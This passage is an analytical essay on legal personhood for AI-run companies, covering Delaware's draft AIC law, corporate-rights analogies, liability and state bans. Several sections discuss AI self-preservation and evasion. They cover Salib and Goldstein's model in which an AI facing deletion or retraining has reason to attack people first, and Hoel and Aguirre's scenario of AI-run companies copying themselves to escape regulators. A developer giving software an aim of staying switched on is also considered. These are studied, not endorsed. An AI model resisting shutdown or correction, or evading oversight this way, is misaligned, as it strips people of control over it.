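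The rules about this member close both routes that Bayern found. An AIC has exactly one member and dissolves if it has none. Unlike the 90-day rule, this is mandatory, so no operating agreement can change it. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, which rules out a pair of AICs that own each other. If the company loses its AI agent, it can continue for a time, but the member has to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

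The member can be a Delaware corporation, partnership, trust or LLC instead of a human being, and during the trial period it has to be an organisation, because individuals cannot apply. The draft does not require that human beings own the organisation. Ines could perhaps form two ordinary LLCs that own each other and make one of them the member of an AIC. The AIC would then have the member the draft requires, and software would run that member too. The committee that approves applications could refuse such a company. If Delaware later opened the form to everyone, the main obstacle would be the requirement to name a human representative, and Ines could hire one.

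### Money, knowledge and control

The draft also puts the member's money at risk by requiring the member to give the company enough cash at the start and keep it adequately capitalised afterwards. Among other things, the company's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets. If that amount were $100,000 and the company had assets of $300,000 and debts of $250,000, the member would have to add a little over $50,000, and a creditor could go to court to make it do so.

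This is stricter than ordinary limited liability, yet under the draft the member is not liable for the company's debts merely by being a member. The two rules are hard to reconcile for a company that keeps losing money, and judges would have to decide how long the member must go on paying. The member is also liable if it uses the company for fraud, or lets the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that a business would take part to test an autonomous company with a liability shield.

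In the Tesco case, judges could treat the cashier's knowledge as Tesco's, but a company managed by an AI may have no human whose knowledge a court could use. Another provision of the draft addresses this by presuming that the company knows any fact that its agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

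These presumptions suit the formal-device view, since they establish legal knowledge and intention without settling whether the software has a mind. They may go further than the drafters meant. If an agent's training data included an old newspaper report that a certain street floods, an AIC that sold a house there might be presumed to know about the flooding, although a human estate agent who had never seen the report would not be. Because the knowledge is only "presumed", the company could probably rebut the presumption by proving that its agent could not have retrieved the fact.

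The company can sue in its own name, but only the member may start or maintain the suit. Zeberkiewicz's remark that AI agents could file lawsuits must therefore mean that they would do so with the member's authority. The member owes the company loyalty and care, but if it diverted a valuable contract to itself, only the member could sue on the company's behalf. Creditors can enforce the duty to contribute capital, and a court might appoint a receiver to wind the company up, but otherwise nobody else could complain for the company. Trust law fills this gap with an enforcer, and Indian courts fill it with a next friend. The member may also dissolve the company whenever it likes. On the derivative view, the AIC thus raises few new problems, because its rights serve the member much as Mary Inc.'s rights serve Mary.

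### A trial that has not begun

The draft would start with a temporary programme, or regulatory sandbox, lasting 30 months. Each company would have 24 months to complete its test, and the act would expire three years after enactment unless legislators extended it. During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organisations and would have to tell them who its member was. Applicants would have to swear that they are technically able to terminate the AI agent when the test ends or as soon as officials suspend it. Officials could also order a company to dissolve if they had reasonable grounds to think that its member was harming the state's interests.

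These rules partly address LoPucki's concern about anonymity, since the public certificate of formation names the member and the company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase. But the public could not obtain the records that applicants send to the regulators, which, as Quinn notes, raises questions about transparency.

Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. Cyndie Romer, a state representative, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027, and it would need a three-fifths majority in each house. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the proposal.

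Patibanda-Sanchez has said she would like to make the rules on AICs permanent law if the trial goes well. Those rules require an AIC to have a member. The promise to be able to terminate the AI agent is in the separate rules for the trial, so legislators would have to add it to the permanent law.

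## The argument from corporate rights to AI entities without members

Delaware's draft would give every AI-run company a member, so there would always be somebody for its rights to serve. Ines's vending-machine LLC has no members, and its software alone controls what it does. A person who wants such an entity to hold rights can argue from ordinary companies as follows.

1. Companies hold legal rights.
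2. Companies feel nothing.
3. So something that feels nothing can hold legal rights.
4. So even if an AI entity feels nothing, that alone does not bar it from holding them.

Few people will dispute the premises, and the conclusion follows from them, but it removes only one objection. Campaigners usually want the stronger conclusion that AI entities should have the rights companies have. That requires a further premise, that companies and AI entities do not differ in any other way that matters. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects American lawyers to be able to make a plausible case along these lines, because law develops by analogy and the courts have already decided so much about corporate rights.

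A story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986 makes the analogy harder to reject. In the version retold in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes 2021), Rupert Personless and some partners start Personless Corporation to make small widgets. It grows, hires workers and sells shares to the public. The founders retire and professional managers take over. Then the company buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen thought the law would treat it much as before. It could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it would still have to keep its promises. The company never had feelings, so anyone who thinks it lost its rights along the way has to say at which step, and why that step mattered.

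Pollman once found the story implausible because it describes a corporation with no human involvement. Reyes answers that blockchains and machine learning now make something close to such a corporation possible.

### The company and the software

"AI entity" can mean a company that software runs, or the software itself. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain why the difference matters. In their example, a grandfather devoted to his art supply business is still distinct from it, since a court can dissolve the business but not him. Similarly, they argue, the legal person in the river cases is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, while the water itself remains an object.

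If this is right, the argument from companies supports rights for Ines's LLC but not for the program that runs it. Grandpa can at least control his business as a person in his own right. The program belongs to the LLC and would have no right to complain if somebody ignored its instructions.

Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "giving rights" to AI. A legislature can create a legal person and assign it whatever rights seem useful, as it does with companies. Or it can recognise somebody who already exists, as it does with a newborn, and then the question is what that individual deserves. They insist that the law cannot upgrade one kind of person to the other. The example of companies is relevant only to the kind that legislatures create.

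### Permission without a reason

On the formal-device view, the modest argument succeeds and hardly needs the example of companies, because a legislature can assign rights to Ines's LLC as easily as to Smith and Co. But the view gives no reason to do so. Chesterman (2026) takes this position on AI in *From Slaves to Synths?*, writing that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none must and for now all should refrain. *Hybrid theory of corporate legal personhood and its application to artificial intelligence* likewise accepts that anything can be a legal person, and adds that there may be strong practical reasons to refuse that status.

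At least four American states prohibit AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes an Idaho legislator, Tammy Nichols, who said that her state wanted to protect human rights and individual accountability. A formalist can accept either Idaho's statute or one that allowed AI personhood, so anyone who thinks the law ought to give AI systems rights needs a reason other than formalism. Salib and Goldstein (2026), for example, would give them the private-law rights of companies because they expect this to make conflict between people and AI less likely.

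It is possible, though, that no legislature will ever deliberately choose. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, raise this worry in their working paper *The Rights Monster* (2026). They argue that almost any rights for AI, including those that come with machine-run companies, would put society on a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. In his summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel points out that companies have collected many person-like rights over several hundred years, and says that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". Companies can spend money to influence elections, so AIs could as well.

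"All" is too strong, since a company that nobody owns could not repeat Hobby Lobby's argument for a religious exemption. But Hoel is right to use *Bellotti* as an example, because its listener-based reasoning does not require a human speaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* describes the personhood of companies and rivers as a "thin" kind, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits but not the vote or free speech. That description fits rivers, but American companies have had much broader rights since the 1970s.

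### Nobody behind the company

A defender of the derivative view will reject the argument's starting point. Companies feel nothing, but on this view they hold their rights for people who do, so they do not show that rights can exist independently of anyone's feelings.

She can also say that Personless Corporation lost its claim when it bought back its last share. Dismissing the workers may have mattered too, if some of the company's rights protected them. Handing management to computers made no difference, because a company with human shareholders and a computer for a manager still holds its property for the shareholders. The claim fails because the company's rights no longer protect any people, and it would also fail for an ownerless company with a human manager.

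Alexander and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion. They hold that corporate legal persons must ultimately be associated with groups of human beings or other natural persons. Chesterman remarks that nearly all juristic persons are aggregations of human actors, though he allows exceptions such as temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

Foundations are a much larger exception. The best derivative justification for them was that people need to commit money to a cause and trust that it will stay committed. Ines could make the same argument. Suppose her machines sell cheap hot meals to a hospital's night staff, and she set up the LLC so that this would continue without her. It is hard to see why her plan deserves less respect than the lighthouse founder's just because software carries it out.

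The answer concerns supervision. If the hospital closes, Ines's software may keep cooking for nobody, whereas the board of a German foundation could change the foundation's purpose with the authority's approval. A defender of the derivative view could therefore accept a memberless AI company under similar supervision, for the sake of Ines and people like her. The company's lack of feelings would not affect the case either way.

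### If a company's aims count

This argument is most awkward for supporters of the own-interest view. They think a company's aims can give it a stake in what happens, whatever its members feel. Ines's software also acts to achieve a goal, as the tabletop robot did, and current AI agents pursue much more complicated goals than either. If aims without feelings are enough to give a company interests, they should be enough for these systems too. Supporters can either accept this and count the interests of vending machines, or explain what is special about a company.

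A theory of well-being does not by itself distinguish a company from an AI program. Simple desire theories imply that both have interests of their own, and theories that require some feeling imply that neither does.

Collins and Kurki, both discussed above, offer something more promising. Collins thinks that a university can feel humiliation through a lecturer who feels it as part of her job, but Ines's LLC has nobody who could feel it on the company's behalf. Kurki thinks that only sentient beings can be wronged, but makes an exception for groups because they consist of sentient beings. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki (2019) concentrates on machines that act autonomously and mentions software that buys and sells shares. If such a program operated through a company with no members, then by Kurki's reasoning about groups the company could be a useful bundle of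 rights and duties, but a broker who cheated it would not wrong it, because it does not consist of sentient beings.

Both replies separate companies from machines by appealing to human feelings, which is a large concession for anyone who held that a company's interests do not depend on such feelings. Collins can still maintain that the university's interest is its own, because the lecturer privately does not share it. It is less clear how a follower of Kurki could answer a critic who suggested that only the members ever mattered.

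Hoel and Aguirre do not face this difficulty, because they do not think companies have rights for their own sake. They cite Innocent IV's point that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from a human being's. On their account, a being has a claim to the human kind of rights only if it has a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can be good or bad for it. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even if they were, a swarm of them would have the wrong sort of consciousness. Their neuroscience is open to dispute, but their position treats companies and machines consistently.

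### Decisions that pass through human minds

Critics of the analogy mention several differences between companies and AI entities besides feelings and membership. If foundations also differ from companies in one of these ways, that difference cannot be a reason to refuse rights only to AI entities.

| | Company with shareholders | Lighthouse foundation | Ines's LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do human beings make its decisions? | Yes | Yes | No |
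| Can anyone copy its decision-maker cheaply? | No | No | Yes |
| Did a founder or maker choose its goal? | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes |
| Can somebody change that goal at will? | Yes, the shareholders | No | No, once Ines has left |

Chesterman's main objection is that a company's decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system may act in ways that even its makers do not understand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that legal responsibility for a company remains tied to identifiable humans. In Chesterman's example, a self-driving car is a legal person, and when it injures somebody, the manufacturer can tell the victim to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing.

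Hoel and Aguirre, like LoPucki, stress that a company run by software has nobody who can go to prison. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports their argument that such a company can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Say that dumping waste illegally saves $1 million and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so in purely financial terms the company comes out $500,000 ahead on average. A human manager would also have to consider a one-in-ten chance of a prison sentence, and few people would run that risk to improve their employer's results. The government could raise the fine above $10 million, but that would not help if the company has only $2 million to lose.

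They also expect prosecutors to struggle with evidence, because the intent of a machine corporation would lie in logs of the software's reasoning, which could fill millions or billions of documents. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since prosecutors have no such record of a dishonest manager's thoughts, and they can search the logs with software as long as the logs are readable. However, some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to follow, a practice Hoel and Aguirre would ban.

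These are good reasons to be careful about letting software run companies with nobody responsible for them, but they are much weaker reasons to think that a company's aims matter and a machine's do not. Three people took part in the tile company's decision to buy the unwanted kiln, and none of them endorsed it. If a company's aims matter because of the human minds behind them, it is odd to protect an aim that no person has.

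On this point foundations are on the same side as companies, since human beings sit on their boards.

### Copies

Hoel observes that people can clone AIs but not human beings, so if AIs had the vote, they would soon outnumber all other voters. This is a decisive reason against giving them the vote, but it also applies to companies, because a landlord could register forty of them before polling day.

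Copying also threatens ordinary liability. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca, who notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split a business among many of them. Suppose a delivery firm has 1,000 drones and $2 million in the bank. If a drone causes a $200,000 injury, the firm can pay. If the owner splits the firm into 1,000 companies, each with one drone and $2,000, the victim can recover only $2,000 and perhaps the damaged drone. Zucca argues that such splitting makes minimum capital requirements for each entity ineffective. He also points out that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once.

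Human owners have also set up many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case of 1966, a man had divided his taxi business among ten companies with two cabs each. But someone had to run them, and each extra company took more work. Software can run the thousandth company as carefully as the first. Registration has always made it cheap to create more legal persons, and AI makes it cheap to add managers to run them.

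Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of what might follow. Thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run companies as less of a worry because governments can dissolve the companies they create, so the question of how to switch such an entity off is "already solved". But dissolving Ines's LLC leaves her program running wherever somebody has a copy, just as dissolving Grandpa's business leaves Grandpa in good health. The state's power to dissolve a company does not let it stop the software unless someone also has the practical means to do so.

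Copies cause a different problem for the own-interest view. If the same program runs a thousand LLCs with the same goal, there may be a thousand interests at stake or only one. If every registered company has its own interests, someone can create interests that compete with people's by filling in forms. If the shared goal is what counts, closing 999 of the companies harms no interest, as long as the last one can do all the work. Ordinary companies rarely raise this problem because each has its own staff and history.

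The software is even harder to count. Alexander and colleagues note that a single system may run on servers in several countries, and that developers update it so often that it can be unclear whether it has learned something or become a different system. They see the corporate form as an advantage here because its founding documents can stipulate what the entity is. Stipulating this settles who owes whom money, but it doesn't help determine how many beings have a stake in the matter.

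Someone could set up ten foundations with identical statutes to look after the same lighthouse. They would raise the same puzzle about interests as AI entities do, but the practical dangers would be much smaller. In Germany, each foundation would need enough assets of its own, recognition from the relevant authority, and board members with time to attend its meetings.

### Goals that somebody else chose

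The remaining objection is that a machine's goals are not its own, because its makers gave them to it. On this view, Ines's software wants to sell lemonade only in the sense that a kettle wants to boil water.

This may be right about the software, but it is no reason to prefer companies. A company's founders choose its first objects, and a foundation is an even clearer case because its board must keep to the founder's recorded will. If a goal doesn't count when somebody else supplied it, the lighthouse foundation has no interests of its own. Anyone who thinks the foundation does have interests, because it has a purpose and a board bound to pursue it, cannot dismiss the software on this ground. The table shows that Ines's LLC is more like a foundation than a company in this respect, because nobody else can change its goals.

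The objection is also hard to reconcile with Chesterman's. He worries that an AI system's actions are opaque even to its creators, and Alexander and colleagues write that AI can act in ways its developers neither programmed nor intended. If so, its makers have not fully determined its aims. A critic can say that a simple vending program merely does what Ines told it and that nobody can answer for what an advanced agent does, but should not say both about the same system.

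A better version of the objection concerns incentives. If aims without feelings could ground claims against other people, anyone could create such claims by writing the aims. A developer who wanted to keep the authorities away from a server could give its software a strong aim of staying switched on, and then appeal to the software's interest in survival. A company could do the same by adding a sentence to its articles. Nobody takes such a sentence as a reason to leave the company alone, which suggests that most of us never thought a company's aims had much weight of their own.

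### Whether the precedent is a good one

Some writers accept the comparison and conclude that AI should not have rights. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) think that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, but they count this as an objection because, in their view, corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. Lisa Siraganian's book *The Problem of Personhood* (2026) considers trees, corporations and robots together. Jacobin's article on the book, *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability, and that technology investors now want to extend it to robots. Verso Books' *Two Problems with Personhood* traces all current movements to expand personhood, whatever their politics, to the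 corporate person.

Criticizing corporate rights is a legitimate reply to the stronger conclusion, that AI entities should have the rights companies have, because an argument from precedent is only as good as the precedent. But someone who deplores *Citizens United* can still agree that an entity may hold rights without feeling anything. If she also thinks companies need property and contracts, she has to decide right by right, as the American courts were supposed to do.

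The history of those courts gives the slippery-slope argument some support, since they extended corporate rights from property and contracts to political speech and religion without a coherent theory. Hoel expects rights for AI to spread faster, because people anthropomorphise AI far more readily than they do companies, and because AI can argue for its own rights. Alexander and colleagues are right that a company cannot turn into a natural person, but this will not stop people from campaigning as though it could. Still, courts can stop partway, as they did when they never gave companies the vote or the privilege against self-incrimination.

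Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They have not yet worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill that role.

Finally, the comparison with companies would be a poor one for an AI system that did feel something. Alexander and colleagues list what it would lack if its only protection were a company in its name. The state could withdraw the company's rights whenever public policy favoured it. Those rights would not include a right to life or to freedom from slavery, which companies do not have. They would also belong to the company, while the AI system remained property. Alexander and colleagues think that today's systems should stay objects in law, and that some future ones may need the status of natural persons. They argue this from the coherence of the law, without assuming anything about sentience. They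 ask, for instance, what will happen when people want to marry their robots.

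## AI legal status justified by its benefits to people

Some lawyers and philosophers would give AI systems legal capacities because doing so would benefit people, without claiming that anything is good or bad for the systems themselves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), for example, treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, such as deciding whom to sanction when an AI agent breaks a contract. These proposals offer the benefit to people as a reason to adopt such arrangements, which the formal-device view allows but does not itself justify.

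### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from a danger to people. They imagine an AI system about as capable as a human being, with goals that partly conflict with those of the company that made it. The company owns the system, so it may delete or retrain it, and the police would help if the system resisted. Deletion would stop the system from pursuing any goals, so it has a reason to strike first. People who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein give each outcome an illustrative value.

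| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever people do, the AI system does better by attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The same holds for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the system would change little, because it already expects deletion.

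Salib and Goldstein think it would be too fragile to give the AI system a right not to be deleted while still letting people make it work for them. People would have to give up at least 1,000 of their gains from exploiting the system for it to do better by obeying than by fighting. If those gains are 5,000, people would keep at most 4,000, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. If the gains are 3,999, people would keep at most 2,999, and the arrangement fails. The system would also expect people to withdraw the right, because it would reduce their gains and give them nothing in return.

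Contracts benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the deal, whoever performs first risks getting nothing. The system would also need property rights, to keep what it earns, and the right to sue anyone who damages it. Companies already have these rights, and Salib and Goldstein point out that they too are non-human agents whose goals differ from people's. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by destroying the other, so both should prefer to keep trading.

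The model does not allow for later gains usually counting for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more deals were needed, which is too optimistic. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all possible future deals add up to only 3,000, and attacking, which is worth 5,000, remains better. The conclusion holds if deals are large or follow one another very quickly. Even then, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

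People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose goal is to discover prime numbers and that is better than people at everything. It might still pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling repair robots would use computing power that could go to finding primes. If it is short of energy instead, which people also need to survive, it no longer has this reason to trade. The argument also fails for a system so powerful that it could defeat people with almost no loss to itself.

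Because their aim is human safety, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some rights that people have, including rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy. They take no firm position on political rights. They would also impose duties, such as reporting how a system uses its computing power. These proposals depend on how a system behaves, not on whether it is conscious.

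### Putting the rights in a company

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue on "purely pragmatic" grounds for giving legal rights to companies that AI systems run and human beings own, which they call A-corps. In their example, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' models, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. Afterwards nobody can say which system did it. An A-corp could act only through a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other systems, and a court could trace an act to a company with assets and an identifiable owner. A manager that needed the company's money and computing power would have a reason to be careful about which systems it trusted with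 them.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a similar structure for the European Union and reports that a pilot in Cyprus is under development. An AI system would run the daily business of a limited company. A human-controlled holding company would own that company, act as its director, and be able to veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing suggests Cyprus or Malta because both countries let one company be the director of another. The articles would forbid work on weapons and require public quarterly reports. Half the profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities.

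Brensing intends the proposal to be neutral on consciousness. The company holds the rights and the AI system holds none, which implies nothing about what anyone owes the system. But spending profits on campaigns for recognition is hardly neutral. Brensing also writes that the company has "legally recognized interests", including self-preservation. Company law recognises no such interest against the owner, since the holding company could close the business just as the bored owner could close her hundred-year-old firm. The interests Brensing lists look more like aims of the AI system.

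Brensing also argues from precaution that treating a conscious system as a mere thing would be a worse mistake than protecting a system that feels nothing. This is a reason to protect the system, but a Cypriot company would do little to protect it, because the rights would belong to the company. Brensing's better argument is that people harmed by an AI system would know whom to sue.

### A thousand companies with one defect

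Knowing whom to sue is useful only if the company can pay. Claudio Zucca's paper, summarised on Legal Theory Blog, gives two reasons to doubt that it could. A business may be split among many companies, as in the drone example, or many companies may share a defective model, which also makes pooling their risk ineffective.

Suppose a thousand small companies each have $1,000 and use an AI agent to prepare tax returns. Each company has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of making an error that costs its customers $100,000. Together, the companies cause an average of $400,000 in harm a year, whether the errors are independent or come from a single defect in a shared model.

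| | Independent errors, no shared fund | Independent errors, shared fund of $1 million | Shared defect, shared fund of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per year | About 4 | About 4 | None in 249 years out of 250, then 1,000 at once |
| Available for each $100,000 loss | $1,000 | $100,000 in about 99.7 per cent of years | $1,000 |

Pooling works well when errors are independent, because ten or fewer companies fail in almost every year, but it is nearly useless against a shared defect. Insurance regulation often requires enough capital to pay claims in 99.5 per cent of years. That rule would require the full $1 million for independent errors but nothing for the shared defect, because the disaster happens less than once in 200 years.

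The developer of the model is in the best position to find the defect. After the fund has paid out, the disaster leaves $99 million unpaid, which averages $396,000 a year. Suppose testing that would prevent the disaster costs $390,000 a year. The testing is worth buying, but the developer has a financial reason to buy it only if the developer bears more than 98 per cent of the unpaid loss. A developer that bears 5 per cent saves only $19,800 a year by testing. Zucca takes the 5 per cent figure from the rules on securitisation, in which a lender sells bundles of loans to investors but must keep some of the risk. People harmed by AI entities resemble those investors, except that they never agreed to take the risk and could not charge for it.

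Zucca would combine the liabilities of entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require developers to hold capital to cover that liability. Combining liabilities deals with an owner who splits one business into a thousand companies, but it would not help in the example, because a single owner of all the companies would still have only $1 million. Compensation would therefore have to come mainly from developers. Requiring an identifiable person to own each A-corp would at least help courts find companies under common control.

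Zucca objects mainly to limited liability, which is compatible with allowing AI-run companies to own property and make contracts. The objection is a bigger problem for the hope that fines will discipline AI systems directly, because a system whose copies run a thousand companies loses very little when a court takes all of one company's assets.

### Rights that the state can end

Salib and Goldstein's bargain also requires AI systems to expect their rights to last. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon explain why whether those rights last depends on the kind of personhood the systems have. The state can end a company's rights by dissolving it, but it cannot end a natural person's. A government can keep a child from using her rights by refusing to issue a birth certificate, but she is still a person and still has them.

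A government would have to justify switching off an AI system that was a natural person. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would still allow a compulsory off-switch. States already quarantine people with infectious diseases and detain some suspects before trial. Suspending an AI system while saving its state and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would be a similarly reversible restriction. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

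They also argue, in a companion paper, that when an AI system's survival is at stake, only the rights of a natural person may reliably secure its cooperation. Salib and Goldstein rely on people's self-interest instead. Foreign companies cannot vote, but governments rarely tax them out of existence because the country would lose their trade. This argument is reasonable for ordinary business but less reassuring for a system that has frightened a government, which would then care less about trade and could easily dissolve the company. An A-corp's human owner would ordinarily receive whatever remained after its debts were paid, so the system that ran it could lose everything it had saved.

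### What the state bans cover

The American states that prohibit AI personhood have worded their bans differently. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI, along with environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Utah's 2024 statute provides that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, and also covers bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023.

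The difference between Idaho's wording and Utah's could matter. A judge who agreed with Alexander and Simon that the law recognises natural persons rather than creating them might say that recognising an AI system as a person grants it nothing, so Idaho's statute does not forbid it. That reading would plainly defeat the statute's purpose, but Utah's wording rules out the argument.

These bans would stop Idaho or Utah from adopting Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give rights directly to AI systems. They do not clearly affect companies with AI managers, such as A-corps, Brensing's pilot and the companies in the Delaware draft, any more than they would affect Ines's LLC.

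Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, proposed a Kentucky bill in September 2026 that would confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). According to Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, the bill aims to ensure that people who use AI to commit crimes remain responsible for them.

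Kentucky could adopt a rule denying AI legal personhood and a rule about responsibility for its use separately. Someone who pays a human accomplice to forge invoices is guilty even though the accomplice is a person, so making AI a person would not by itself excuse a fraudster who used it. Denying AI personhood would not stop him from claiming that the software acted on its own. The rule about responsibility deals with the fraudster whether or not AI is a person.

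### Whose rights they would be

If an AI-run company has rights only because this benefits people, the rights may not really be the company's. Under the will theory, holding a right requires control over it. An A-corp's AI manager could decide whether to enforce a contract or release the other party, so the company would have that control. In Brensing's structure, a human can veto the decision and so shares the control.

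The interest theory of rights is more restrictive, because it requires a right-holder to have some interest of its own. Other people's interests can help to justify a right, as when a journalist protects a source, but the journalist also has a slight interest in doing so. If nothing can be good or bad for a company or its software, then on this theory their contractual rights are a way of protecting people.

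Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AI systems to have goals, because rights can work as an incentive only if they help a system achieve its goals. But an incentive can change what a system does even if nothing is good or bad for it, just as a fine can change what profit-seeking software does.

Suppose an AI-run company has paid for ten years of computing time. After three years, engineers find a cheap way to keep AI systems harmless, and the legislature cancels the contract and keeps the money. People could object because the company's owner has lost money and other firms may worry about their own contracts. If the legislature compensated the owner and reassured the firms, someone who supported the company's rights only for people's sake would have little left to object to, but someone who thought the company had rights for its own sake would still say that the legislature had cheated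 it.

An AI system that foresaw such a cancellation would have less reason to trust the rights. Salib and Goldstein can reply that people would also lose the vaccines and other goods they got from trade, so they would have a reason to honour the contracts even after the danger had passed. If so, the rights would be secure for as long as people expected to gain from the trade.
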